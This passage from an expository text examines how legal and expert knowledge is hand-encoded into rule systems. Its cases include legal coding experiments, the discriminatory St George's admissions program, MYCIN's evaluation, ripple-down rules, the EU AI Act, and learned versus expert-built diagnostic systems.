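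Some of the differences between coders affected how the law was represented. For the section on "research or study", one coder used a single term for both, while another used separate terms. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single term risked losing that distinction. The coder who separated them used 106 terms in total in the first week, compared with a colleague's 47. Elsewhere in the same section, the Act lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard. Two coders recorded these as obligations, but the third didn't, which could make a legal duty look like a description.

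The coders used an asterisk to mark some vague phrases that a person would have to interpret. They did this for news reporting and added a note to check the case law. The asterisk is an honest way to handle a phrase whose meaning depends on the facts of each case, and Australian courts won't settle such questions before there is a real dispute. But someone building a simple website on top of the code could easily leave the asterisk out.

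Witt and colleagues recommend checking the code's form and its legal meaning separately, because making a rule tidier can change its meaning. Agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right. If all three had agreed in their meeting to merge research and study, their versions would have been more similar, but none would have kept the court's distinction between the two.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

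Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, looked at whether the finished programs gave correct advice. They gave 15 teams up to five hours to build a web tool from an extract of American bankruptcy law. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and similar payments, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship". The structure is simple because each debt has to be considered separately, but only 2 of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about all three types. The advice from several tools implied that users could escape a debt for fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair noticed that this seemed wrong but decided it was what the text meant. Other tools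 stopped as soon as a user reported owing child support, so someone who also had student loans would not learn that those might be cancelled.

One of the nine teams without a legal expert got the structure right, as did one of the six teams that had an expert. These numbers are too small to rule out some benefit from legal help, but that help clearly wasn't enough. The law students generally understood the law and put it into outlines or flowcharts, but these sometimes left out what should happen after a particular answer. The computer scientists filled the gaps by guessing. Half of the law students took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program files worked and wrote instructions in a form close to code.

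The teams also had to deal with "undue hardship", a term Congress left to the courts to define. Most courts ask whether repayment would prevent the debtor from maintaining a minimal standard of living, whether that situation is likely to last, and whether the debtor has tried to repay. A minority use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

| How the tool handled "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
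|---|---|---|
| Ignored it and treated all student loans as uncancellable | 1 | 0 |
| Left the user to decide what it meant | 6 | 0 |
| Took a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Used a strict or narrowed version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The teams in the fourth row had done their research, but they wanted conditions that a computer could check, and the easiest ones to check were harsher. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, which was about $30,000 for a family of four. A family earning $31,000 would automatically fail that test, although courts have cancelled loans for people above the line. Another tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, whereas judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a pet. These teams don't seem to have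 intended to be tough on debtors, but they made a value judgement about who deserves relief while trying to solve a programming problem.

The participants were mostly happy with their work. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists would have put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record its output as the official decision. Four of the six law students accepted the website use, but none accepted the use by court clerks.

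Escher and colleagues caution that their participants were students and recent graduates working for a few hours, in conditions closer to a weekend coding event than to a company that has refined its tax software for decades. A professional team with proper tests would probably have caught the student-loan loophole. It might not have caught the problem with the poverty line, because a test written by the same team would use the same definition of hardship. Large organisations also release systems with errors. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, in which encoded legal errors led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe.

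### Language models and lawmakers as coders

Language models can now draft rules like these. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models turn an Australian consumer code for telecommunications into the same kind of logic that Witt's coders used, and reported promising agreement with rules written by experts. This could save a lot of time, but agreement with an expert is a limited test. Three trained coders working separately can produce almost no matching rules, so a model might match one expert closely and differ from another who had read the law just as carefully. Where decided court cases exist, running the model's rules and the expert's rules on them would be a better check.

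A stronger model should make fewer mistakes like the student-loan one, but it can't find the correct meaning of "undue hardship" in the statute, because Congress didn't define the term.

Governments could instead write the law and the code together. Sergot and colleagues saw this possibility when they showed their program to officials who had helped to draft the Nationality Act. If the drafters had tried to encode the section on abandoned babies, they might have noticed that it didn't cover parents who turn up later, and they could have asked ministers what should happen. In *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office reports sharing its work on computer-readable law with drafting offices across the Commonwealth. When drafters do the encoding, they have more authority to make these choices than a student does. This doesn't make the law any fairer,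 because an unfair rule, such as the one about unmarried fathers, can still be written in perfect logic.

### The admissions program at St George's

Laws set out what people decided should happen in general, while past decisions show what they did in particular cases, including things they would not acknowledge in an official policy.

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had around 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70 percent of the people it interviewed. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to take over choosing whom to interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, explains that he wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies in how the staff chose.

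Franglen studied how the selectors chose and wrote a program that gave each applicant a score. He then adjusted it until its results matched the selection panel's gradings, and by 1979 the correlation was 90 to 95 percent. From 1982, the program did all the initial selection.

The application form had no question about race, so the program used each applicant's surname and place of birth to class them as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. Neither deduction was based on academic results.

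Franglen's method shows how such weights can get into a program without anyone deciding that they are fair. If selectors turned down 10 of 100 applicants only because they had foreign names, a program that ignores names but otherwise copies the selectors perfectly would match 90 percent of their decisions. Adding a deduction for foreign names would raise the match to 100 percent. A builder who measures success only by agreement with the selectors would therefore rate the discriminatory version higher.

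The smaller deduction may also have done more harm than its size suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 applicants at each score just above the cutoff, of whom 2 have non-European names and 8 are women. Deducting 15 points from each applicant with a non-European name would turn away 30 people, and deducting three points from each woman would turn away 24. A team should therefore consider both how large a weight is and how many people it affects.

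The editorial stresses that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. That is fair to Franglen in one sense, since he had copied his colleagues' behaviour. But human selectors vary, and if some marked down foreign names while others didn't, an applicant with such a name had some chance of getting a fair selector. A program that reproduces their average behaviour applies the deduction to every applicant with a foreign name, which could remove that chance. It also preserves the attitudes of the late 1970s until someone changes the weights. Once the program had replaced the selectors at this stage, they no longer read the forms of the applicants it rejected, so they had little opportunity to notice a pattern.

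### How the discrimination came to light

In December 1986, two senior lecturers at the school, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. IEEE Spectrum reports that the complaint followed an internal review at the school. The commission, which had the power to enforce Britain's law against racial discrimination, opened an inquiry.

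It published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3 percent of all applicants, but it equals about one-eighth of the number of interviews the school gave. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, the school would have offered places to about 40 of them.

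The commission decided not to serve the school with a formal notice to stop discriminating. In Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, a minister stated that the school accepted the finding and had revised its admissions procedures. By the time of the editorial, the school had offered places to three applicants it had turned down and was trying to contact others.

People had long suspected medical schools of discrimination, but it is difficult to prove against a selection panel. A selector who rejects an applicant can cite a dull personal statement or doubtful motivation, and nobody can have the same selector judge the form again with a different surname and no memory of the first reading. Anyone with access to Franglen's program could change the surname, run the form again and see the score fall. They could also read the deduction in the code. The program's explicit weights applied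 the discrimination to every applicant, but they also left the school very little room to dispute it.

But the program did all the initial selection for more than four years before Burke and Collier complained about its bias. The commission criticised the staff because many didn't know what was in the program, and those who did had failed to report the bias. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains, and that nobody have sole responsibility for any stage.

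Some staff might have defended the deductions as a rough way of allowing for two real concerns mentioned in the editorial, that some overseas doctors speak poor English and that women may take time off to raise children. The editorial rejects foreign names as a test of English and points out that these applicants would all have had a good command of the language anyway, so this defence of the deduction for names would have rested on a factual error. The deduction for women depends on more than facts, because even if women did take more time off, somebody would still have to decide whether that was a good reason to turn them away. The editorial argues that the health service should provide childcare instead.

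St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. This doesn't prove that Westminster discriminated more, because nobody knew how many people with such names had applied there. The commission therefore recommended asking applicants about their racial origin, which would give every school the information that Franglen's program had been guessing from surnames. The lack of data on applicants also weakens the minister's reassurance to Parliament that there was no general evidence of discrimination against women, who made up almost half of enrolments. St George's had been taking points off women's scores, which enrolment figures could not have shown.

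## Testing, correcting and answering for a hand-built system

Franglen tested the St George's program against the selection panel's gradings, so a high score showed only that the program matched what the panel had done. Testing any hand-built system involves similar choices, because people pick the cases, judge the answers, and decide what counts as correct when the judges disagree.

*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, explains that the team could have judged the program's advice against what turned out to be true, such as which bacterium the laboratory eventually grew, or against what experts would recommend with the same information. The team chose the second standard, so MYCIN counted as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both were wrong. If MYCIN covered the four most likely bacteria and the patient had a fifth that nobody could have expected,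 it seemed wrong to call the advice a mistake. Patients also sometimes die after the best treatment or recover after a poor one. Agreement with experts is a fair way to judge a decision made with limited information, but, as with PUFF and Pathfinder, it can't expose an error that the experts share.

The choice of test cases matters too. Testing a program on realistic patients can show how often it gives good advice, but may not reveal its strangest faults. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's closing chapter, MYCIN accepted John McCarthy's deliberately false statement that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, came from a male patient.

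### Grading MYCIN's advice

In the first formal test, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved of just under 75 percent of it. The team improved the rules and tried again with ten specialists, half of them from other centres. Approval was still about 75 percent, and some of the specialists took more than a year to return their forms.

This was disappointing, because the team had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90 percent of cases before any hospital used it. But nobody knew what score a good doctor would get. The specialists also knew they were grading a computer, and some seemed to apply a different standard to it. One objected, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge."

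*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a third test that dealt with both problems. Yu and Fagan were the main writers of MYCIN's rules for meningitis, an infection around the brain, so they needed outsiders to choose the cases and judge the answers. A doctor who didn't know the rules picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a specialist in training, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written summaries. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

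Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They were asked to write down their own recommendation first, then rate each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

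| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable | Cases where most evaluators accepted it (of 10) | Cases where it missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it received only two more acceptable ratings out of 80 than the best faculty specialist. This is good evidence that its advice on these cases was about as acceptable as a specialist's, but very weak evidence that its advice was better.

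In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these cases, four evaluators made the same choice. The other four added chloramphenicol until the laboratory could identify the bacterium, and they rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. Adding a second drug makes the treatment less likely to miss the infection but exposes the patient to more side effects, so the evaluators seem to have disagreed at least partly about which risk is worse.

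The doctors who treated the patients tended to prescribe more drugs than MYCIN did. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Yet they also won a majority in seven cases, so a hospital that saw only that score could not have told their policy from MYCIN's.

### How far the evaluators disagreed

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, later reanalysed the 800 ratings. He counted a prescription as generally acceptable if at least six of the eight evaluators accepted it, and generally unacceptable if no more than two did. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 fell in between.

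Two evaluators agreed about a given prescription 59.1 percent of the time on average. That is little better than chance. The evaluators accepted 53.5 percent of prescriptions overall, and two people who accepted that share at random would agree about

0.535² + 0.465² = 0.50

of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly (0.59 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.18. The two invented doctors who couldn't agree about which children looked pale scored 0.2.

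Letsinger found no simple explanation for the disagreement. It wasn't concentrated in a few odd cases or prescribers, and it didn't come from some evaluators being stricter than others. There were signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too slight to explain much. Evaluators rejected a prescription identical to their own 15 times, and in 22 instances an evaluator rated identical prescriptions differently, perhaps because they noticed differences in dose that they had been told to ignore. These inconsistent ratings made up less than 5 percent of the total. Yu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the cases was partly responsible for the disagreement and expect specialists to agree more about routine ones.

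Where Letsinger could match an evaluator's own recommendation to one of the ten original prescriptions, he also scored it using the other evaluators' ratings. The evaluators averaged about 70 percent, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. This weakens the claim that MYCIN outperformed human experts, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because evaluators could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

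The team also reran the meningitis cases with different certainty factors, and MYCIN's advice hardly changed over a wide range of values. This suggests that small errors in the numbers did little harm, but also that this test would probably have missed them.

Nobody found out whether MYCIN helped patients. The team planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and stopped developing the infectious-disease rules in 1978. By then the team had learned that many of the obstacles were not medical, such as the 50 or 60 questions a doctor had to answer by typing.

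### Changing rules that somebody else wrote

When a test exposes an error, somebody has to correct it without damaging the rest of the program. MYCIN's team reran old cases after each change, which catches sudden damage but is less likely to catch a gradual change in what the program's terms mean.

As the team added rules to MYCIN, its term for whether an organism found in a sample was "significant" came to cover both evidence that the patient had an infection and evidence that the sample was uncontaminated. Clancey calls this concept broadening. The first can be present without the second, since a very sick patient's blood sample may contain only harmless skin bacteria that the needle picked up. Clancey points out that the program can still perform correctly while its terms get vaguer, as long as each rule author links the data to the conclusion they want to influence. A team could therefore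 see good test results for years while its rules became harder to understand.

In 1983 Clancey thought a better-organised rule language would prevent this. Ten years later he considered the problem an inherent part of changing any representation. If he was right, a team can't prevent it through better design and has to keep checking what its terms have come to mean.

Rules are also hard to change without the people who wrote them. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with those people to work out what each part was for. One rule about protein in the spinal fluid was a table of five ranges, with several certainty factors in each. An expert could summarise it by saying that low protein suggests a virus, and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. A doctor new to the project had only the table, and would have had to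 find that pattern before safely changing any of the numbers.

The MYCIN project had no tool for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts. Its best solution was to appoint a knowledge base "czar" who kept all the rules consistent. This probably made the rules more coherent, but it also gave one person's preferences a great deal of influence. After St George's, by contrast, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended that nobody have sole responsibility for any stage.

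### Ripple-down rules

GARVAN-ES1, built at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, added comments to thyroid test results to help family doctors interpret them. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain.

Compton and Jansen concluded that experts never report how they reach a decision. Instead, they justify why it is correct, and the justification depends on the situation. A doctor who is asked why a child can stay at home might answer that the temperature is under 39°C and the child looks well. That is a good answer for a four-year-old, but it becomes dangerous when an engineer stores it as a rule for all children.

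Their solution, ripple-down rules, keeps each justification attached to the case that prompted it. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains the method. The telephone fever program can illustrate one correction, using invented children.

1. The program contains the rule "if the temperature is under 39°C and the child looks well, advise care at home". The doctor wrote it for Mia, who is four, and the program stored her details with it. She is the rule's cornerstone case.
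2. A parent calls about Leo, who is six weeks old, has a temperature of 38.4°C and looks well. The program advises care at home. The doctor who reviews the call disagrees, because a baby this young needs to see a doctor urgently.
3. The program lists the differences between Leo and Mia, such as their age and sex.
4. The doctor chooses age and enters "under three months". The program checks that this is true of Leo and false of Mia, then saves a new rule as an exception to the old one, with Leo as its cornerstone case.

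From then on, whenever the first rule applies, the inference engine also checks the exception. If the exception applies too, its advice replaces the first rule's. Mia would still get the same answer. The doctor didn't edit the old rule or need to understand any others, so the thousandth correction should take little more effort than the tenth.

The check doesn't show whether the doctor chose the right age limit. "Under six months" is also true of Leo and false of Mia, so the program would have accepted that too. Four-month-olds it used to keep at home would then be sent to a doctor, with no warning that the advice had changed. The check also wouldn't settle the two paediatricians' earlier disagreement about this limit, so the program would contain the view of whichever one happened to review Leo's call.

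When the thyroid system was rebuilt with ripple-down rules, its 650 complicated rules became about 550 simpler ones. Rules could be added at ten an hour, up from about two a day. Some of that gain may have come from rebuilding a system whose correct answers were already well understood.

Later systems are stronger evidence, because experts built them during their ordinary work. *Paul Compton's home page* describes PEIRS, a system for interpreting pathology reports that reached 2,000 rules. It went out of use because a new hospital information system couldn't send it cases, a problem that better rules would not have fixed. Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* reports that pathologists at another laboratory wrote more than 16,000 rules as a minor addition to their normal duties. DEC, by comparison, needed 59 technical staff. Compton helped invent the method, so an independent comparison would be welcome,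 but the pathologists would have struggled to write 16,000 rules this way if each one had made the next much harder to add.

All of this depends on somebody noticing that an answer is wrong. A pathologist who reads the program's comments can notice. At St George's, nobody read the forms of the applicants the program rejected, so nothing would have prompted a correction. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes a partial remedy in which the program detects when a case is beyond its competence and requests help. In December 2024, Compton still listed this as an aim of current research.

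### What readable rules offer the people affected

People often defend hand-written rules by saying that anyone can read them. MYCIN's team assumed that doctors would not accept advice from a program they couldn't question, so they let doctors type WHY to see why the program requested a fact and HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. But these explanations, called rule traces, show which rules the program used and seldom why anyone wrote them.

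Sometimes there is no good reason for what a system does. MYCIN could ask whether a patient was an alcoholic before asking about steroid treatment because someone had entered the alcoholism rule (number 535) before the steroid rule (number 543). A doctor who wondered about the order could easily have mistaken it for medical reasoning.

Rules with very different justifications also look alike. *Major Lessons from This Work* compares a rule based on a chance pattern, that *E. coli* has infected proportionally more left-handed people at one hospital, with a rule based on a causal fact, that the drug streptomycin can cause deafness. A patient refused a drug would want to know which kind of rule led to the refusal. MYCIN's rules had space for an author, a date and a written justification, but the program could only print this text and couldn't reason with it.

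Someone who knows the reason for a rule can also tell when it no longer applies, as with the tetracycline rule in a life-threatening infection. Clancey gives the example of a fungal meningitis people normally caught by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley. One year it appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had blown the organism there. A doctor who understood why travel mattered could adapt at once, while a program that had only a rule about travel would have kept checking whether the patient had been to the valley.

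Clancey wrote a program that gave better explanations by relating MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the steps of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholics have weak defences and can breathe in organisms from the mouth and throat. This explains the medicine, but not why the expert chose a particular certainty factor or which mistake they were trying to avoid.

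He later suggested that whenever teams change a rule, they record what was wrong with the previous version. Ripple-down rules do some of this automatically. A parent who asked why the fever program treats young babies differently could hear about a case like Leo's, but wouldn't learn why the limit was three months unless the doctor had written that down.

A rule trace is more useful for discovering unfair treatment, like the deductions at St George's, than for justifying a decision. But readable rules help the people affected only if someone shows them the rules. MYCIN's team designed its explanations for doctors, and St George's didn't show applicants their scores.

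### Hand-written rules under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on the makers and users of some AI systems, and a hand-written program can count as an AI system under the Act. The definition depends largely on whether a system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, lists "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques for this, along with machine learning. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

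Those two statements are hard to reconcile, since people also define the rules of an expert system. In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition, which make inference the test. Under them, a system counts as AI if it reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded, and one of their examples is an early expert system for medical diagnosis. They exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions. MYCIN would therefore almost certainly count as AI, unlike a spreadsheet that adds up expenses.

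It is harder to say whether the Act covers a points system like the one at St George's. The Act lists AI that decides admission to education among its high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties. But if staff set every weight by hand and the program only added them up, the school could argue that the system involved no inference and so wasn't AI. Laws against discrimination would still apply, but the Act's duties might not, even though adding up points can turn people away as unfairly as a chain of 500 rules can.

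In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk duties, but it did not propose changing the definition. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of the rules that applied might explain the system's role, but a hospital or school that never recorded why it adopted those rules could struggle to meaningfully explain the main elements of its decision.

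## Hand-built and learned systems compared on the same task

Researchers compared systems built by asking experts with systems whose rules a program worked out from past cases. On both tasks, diagnosing soybean diseases and abdominal pain, the systems based on past cases were more accurate. They still reflected people's value judgements, because people decided what to record about each case, whose conclusions counted as correct and which mistakes mattered most.

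### Two sets of rules for soybean diseases

PLANT/ds, an expert system from the University of Illinois, helped growers identify soybean diseases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) described two knowledge bases for it. For the first, plant pathologists explained how they make diagnoses, and the researchers turned the explanations into rules. For the second, a program derived its own rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. The researchers then ran both sets of rules on 340 cases.

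| Measure | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules listed the right disease almost as often as the learned rules did, but ranked it first much less often. The ranking depends on numbers, some of which the researchers supplied themselves.

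Many of the pathologists' rules separate significant conditions, which a plant with the disease should nearly always meet, from confirmatory ones, which only add support. The program scores how well the plant fits each condition, from 0 to 1, and averages the scores within each group. If *S* is the average for the significant conditions and *C* the average for the confirmatory ones, the rule's total is

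0.8*S* + 0.2*C*.

Michalski and colleagues assumed the 0.8 and 0.2. Their worked example is a plant that falls ill in August, in normal weather, with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves.

| Disease | Significant conditions | Confirmatory conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powdery mildew | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 |
| Downy mildew | 6 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79 |

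The program ranks powdery mildew first and also lists downy mildew, whose total is above the cutoff of 0.65 and within 0.2 of the highest. If the mildew had been on the lower surface, downy mildew would have scored 0.90 and powdery mildew would have fallen just below the cutoff, so the program would have shown the grower only downy mildew.

The published calculation seems to contain an error. The downy mildew rule has eight significant conditions, not seven, and the plant meets seven of them, so the total should be 0.80. The correction doesn't change the diagnosis.

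The choice of weights can change which disease scores highest. Suppose a plant meets all the significant conditions for disease A and none of the confirmatory ones, but three-quarters of the significant conditions for disease B and all of the confirmatory ones. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the diseases tie. With 0.9 and 0.1, A scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.78, and with 0.7 and 0.3, B does, by 0.83 to 0.70. Some of the gap between 71.8 and 97.6 percent may therefore come from the researchers' weights rather than from the pathologists' mistakes. The researchers did choose the cutoffs and the ways of combining scores by experiment, separately for each set of rules, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

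The learned rules have oddities too. The rule for purple seed stain accepts either of two sets of conditions. One includes discoloured seeds, but the other requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and a normal seed size. A pathologist would probably include the discolouration in any description of the disease. The second set works as long as no other disease in the collection fits it, but a new disease that damaged seeds without changing their size could get the same diagnosis.

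People also made most of the choices behind the learned rules. The researchers picked 41 descriptors that a grower could judge without a microscope, such as the month and the condition of the stem. Pathologists supplied the diagnoses, so a high score means only that the program agreed with experts, as with PUFF. The learned rules matched pathologists' diagnoses better than the rules based on pathologists' explanations. This fits the other evidence that experts can do more than they can describe.

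In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield doubts that learning from examples avoids this problem. If experts can't fully explain how they decide, they may also be unable to choose the right examples or list the features that matter. In Bloomfield's example, a program that learns from patients who all have different ages could sort them perfectly by age, even if age had nothing to do with the disease. An expert would notice that mistake, but might accept an irrelevant feature that sounded more plausible.

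Bloomfield also gave Expert-Ease, a commercial rule-learning program, ten points on a graph, each labelled according to whether it was on the line where *x* equals *y*. The program did not find that rule, because it could only test *x* and *y* separately unless somebody suggested comparing them. Instead, it divided the graph into "yes" and "no" areas, which classified the ten points correctly but would misjudge many others.

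### Mistakes in the rules and mistakes in the data

Around 1990, Marion Edwards reanalysed the pathologists' rules using a public copy of the soybean data from the University of California, Irvine. Her notes, in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992), describe problems with two rules. One of them, for rhizoctonia root rot, required less rain than normal, but all ten cases in the public data had more. Michalski's group sent her another file, in which ten of the 17 cases had more rain than normal and only one had less. Edwards reversed the condition. The original condition could have been a pathologist's mistake or a "less than" sign typed the wrong way round.

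For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or heavy rain, while the learned rule required normal or light rain. The public data supported the learned rule, but the other file supported the pathologists' rule. Edwards first changed the pathologists' rule to fit the public data, then changed the data to fit the rule. The program identified half of the cases after either change, so its accuracy on this disease could not show which version was right.

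The data also contained contradictions. 144 cases described a plant that had a normal stem but had fallen over. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Another 39 cases recorded a colour for stem cankers that the plant didn't have. After she corrected the contradictions, the program wrongly suggested brown stem rot 73 fewer times, but its average identification rate rose only from 82.9 to 83.0 percent, so a team that looked only at the average would not have noticed the errors.

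Edwards could not reproduce the results that Michalski and Chilausky had published in 1980, even for simple rules, and suspected that her data differed from theirs. The public version of the data had 35 features for each plant, the file from Michalski's group had 50, and neither seems to have been the original, so her findings don't show that the original comparison was wrong. They do show that a learned system can inherit clerical errors much as a hand-built one can, and that the errors may be harder to find in the learned system. A pathologist could spot the rain condition by reading one line, but Edwards had to compare two columns across hundreds of plants to find the swapped codes.

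### Probabilities from records and from doctors

In Leeds, Tim de Dombal and colleagues developed a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. It chose between seven conditions, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors never find a cause that needs surgery. The program used Bayes' rule:

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

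For each of the seven conditions, it multiplies how common the condition is by how often patients with it have each of the findings. It then scales the results so that the seven probabilities add up to 1.

People chose which conditions and findings the program would use, but its probabilities came from patients' records. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the developers also tested whether doctors interpreted each finding in the same way, and left out the findings that doctors interpreted differently. In the first trial, of 304 patients in 1971, the program's leading diagnosis was right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

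Collecting enough records took a lot of work, and some researchers thought that doctors' estimates could replace them. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) tested this in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain Using Estimates Provided by Clinicians*. They ran the program on 472 patients, first using probabilities from the records of 600 past patients and then using estimates from six clinicians. Its accuracy was about 91 percent with the records and about 82 percent with the estimates. This is a cleaner comparison than the soybean one because the main difference between the two runs was the source of the probabilities.

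Moderate errors in the estimates can have a large effect because the program multiplies the estimates together. Suppose a finding is 1.5 times as likely with appendicitis as with non-specific pain, but a clinician thinks it is 2.5 times as likely. If five such findings are present and the initial chance of appendicitis is 1 in 10, the program calculates a probability of 46 percent using the correct figure and 92 percent using the clinician's. The patient might wait for another examination in the first case and go straight to surgery in the second. But MYCIN's meningitis advice hardly changed when its team altered the certainty factors, so the Leeds result doesn't mean that expert estimates are equally risky in every kind of program.

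The Leeds group also found that unaided clinicians did best when the scoring penalised errors harshly. This could happen if, in a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a program diagnosed 91 correctly and 9 wrongly, while a doctor diagnosed 80 correctly and 5 wrongly and left 15 undecided.

| Scoring | Program | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 82 | 75 |
| +1 if right, −5 if wrong | 46 | 55 |

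Someone has to choose between these scoring systems based on how much harm a confident mistake does compared with a delay, and they can't determine that from the records.

### Moving the program to other hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a test of the program on 16,737 patients in eight British centres. By then the program used data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Its leading diagnosis was right in 68.2 percent of the 5,739 cases where the researchers could check it, far below the figure from Leeds. Adams and colleagues point out that more junior doctors were using it this time.

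The doctors' own first diagnoses improved from 45.6 percent correct before the program arrived to 65.3 percent afterwards. But the doctors also had to fill in a structured form for every patient, which listed what to ask and examine, and some received feedback on their performance. Four of the centres tested these changes separately. The form alone raised accuracy from 45.7 to 56.7 percent, and the form and the computer together raised it to 64.8 percent. More than half of that improvement came from the form, which people had written by hand and which involved no calculation.

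Adams and colleagues also counted "bad" diagnostic errors separately. An error was bad if the patient turned out to need an emergency operation but the first doctor had made no diagnosis or had suggested a condition that didn't need surgery. These errors fell from 6.3 to 2.7 percent. The researchers reported the opposite mistake, unnecessary operations, separately, and those fell too. A hospital that cared about only one of these mistakes could have reduced it at the expense of the other. Most of these figures compare two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed.

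Graham Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, got much worse results from 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, compared with 65 percent for the clinicians. He concluded that systems based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. His review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) attributed much of the benefit in earlier trials to structured data collection and some to feedback. The 1986 trial supports him about the data-collection forms, but it is less clear that the computers were useless, since accuracy rose by a further eight points in the group that used them.

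Hasman gives two reasons why the program was hard to move between hospitals. The first is that family doctors refer different patients in different places, so a disease may be more common among patients at one hospital than at another. The same findings should give a lower probability of appendicitis where it is rarer, so a hospital may badly overestimate that probability if it uses records from a hospital where appendicitis is more common.

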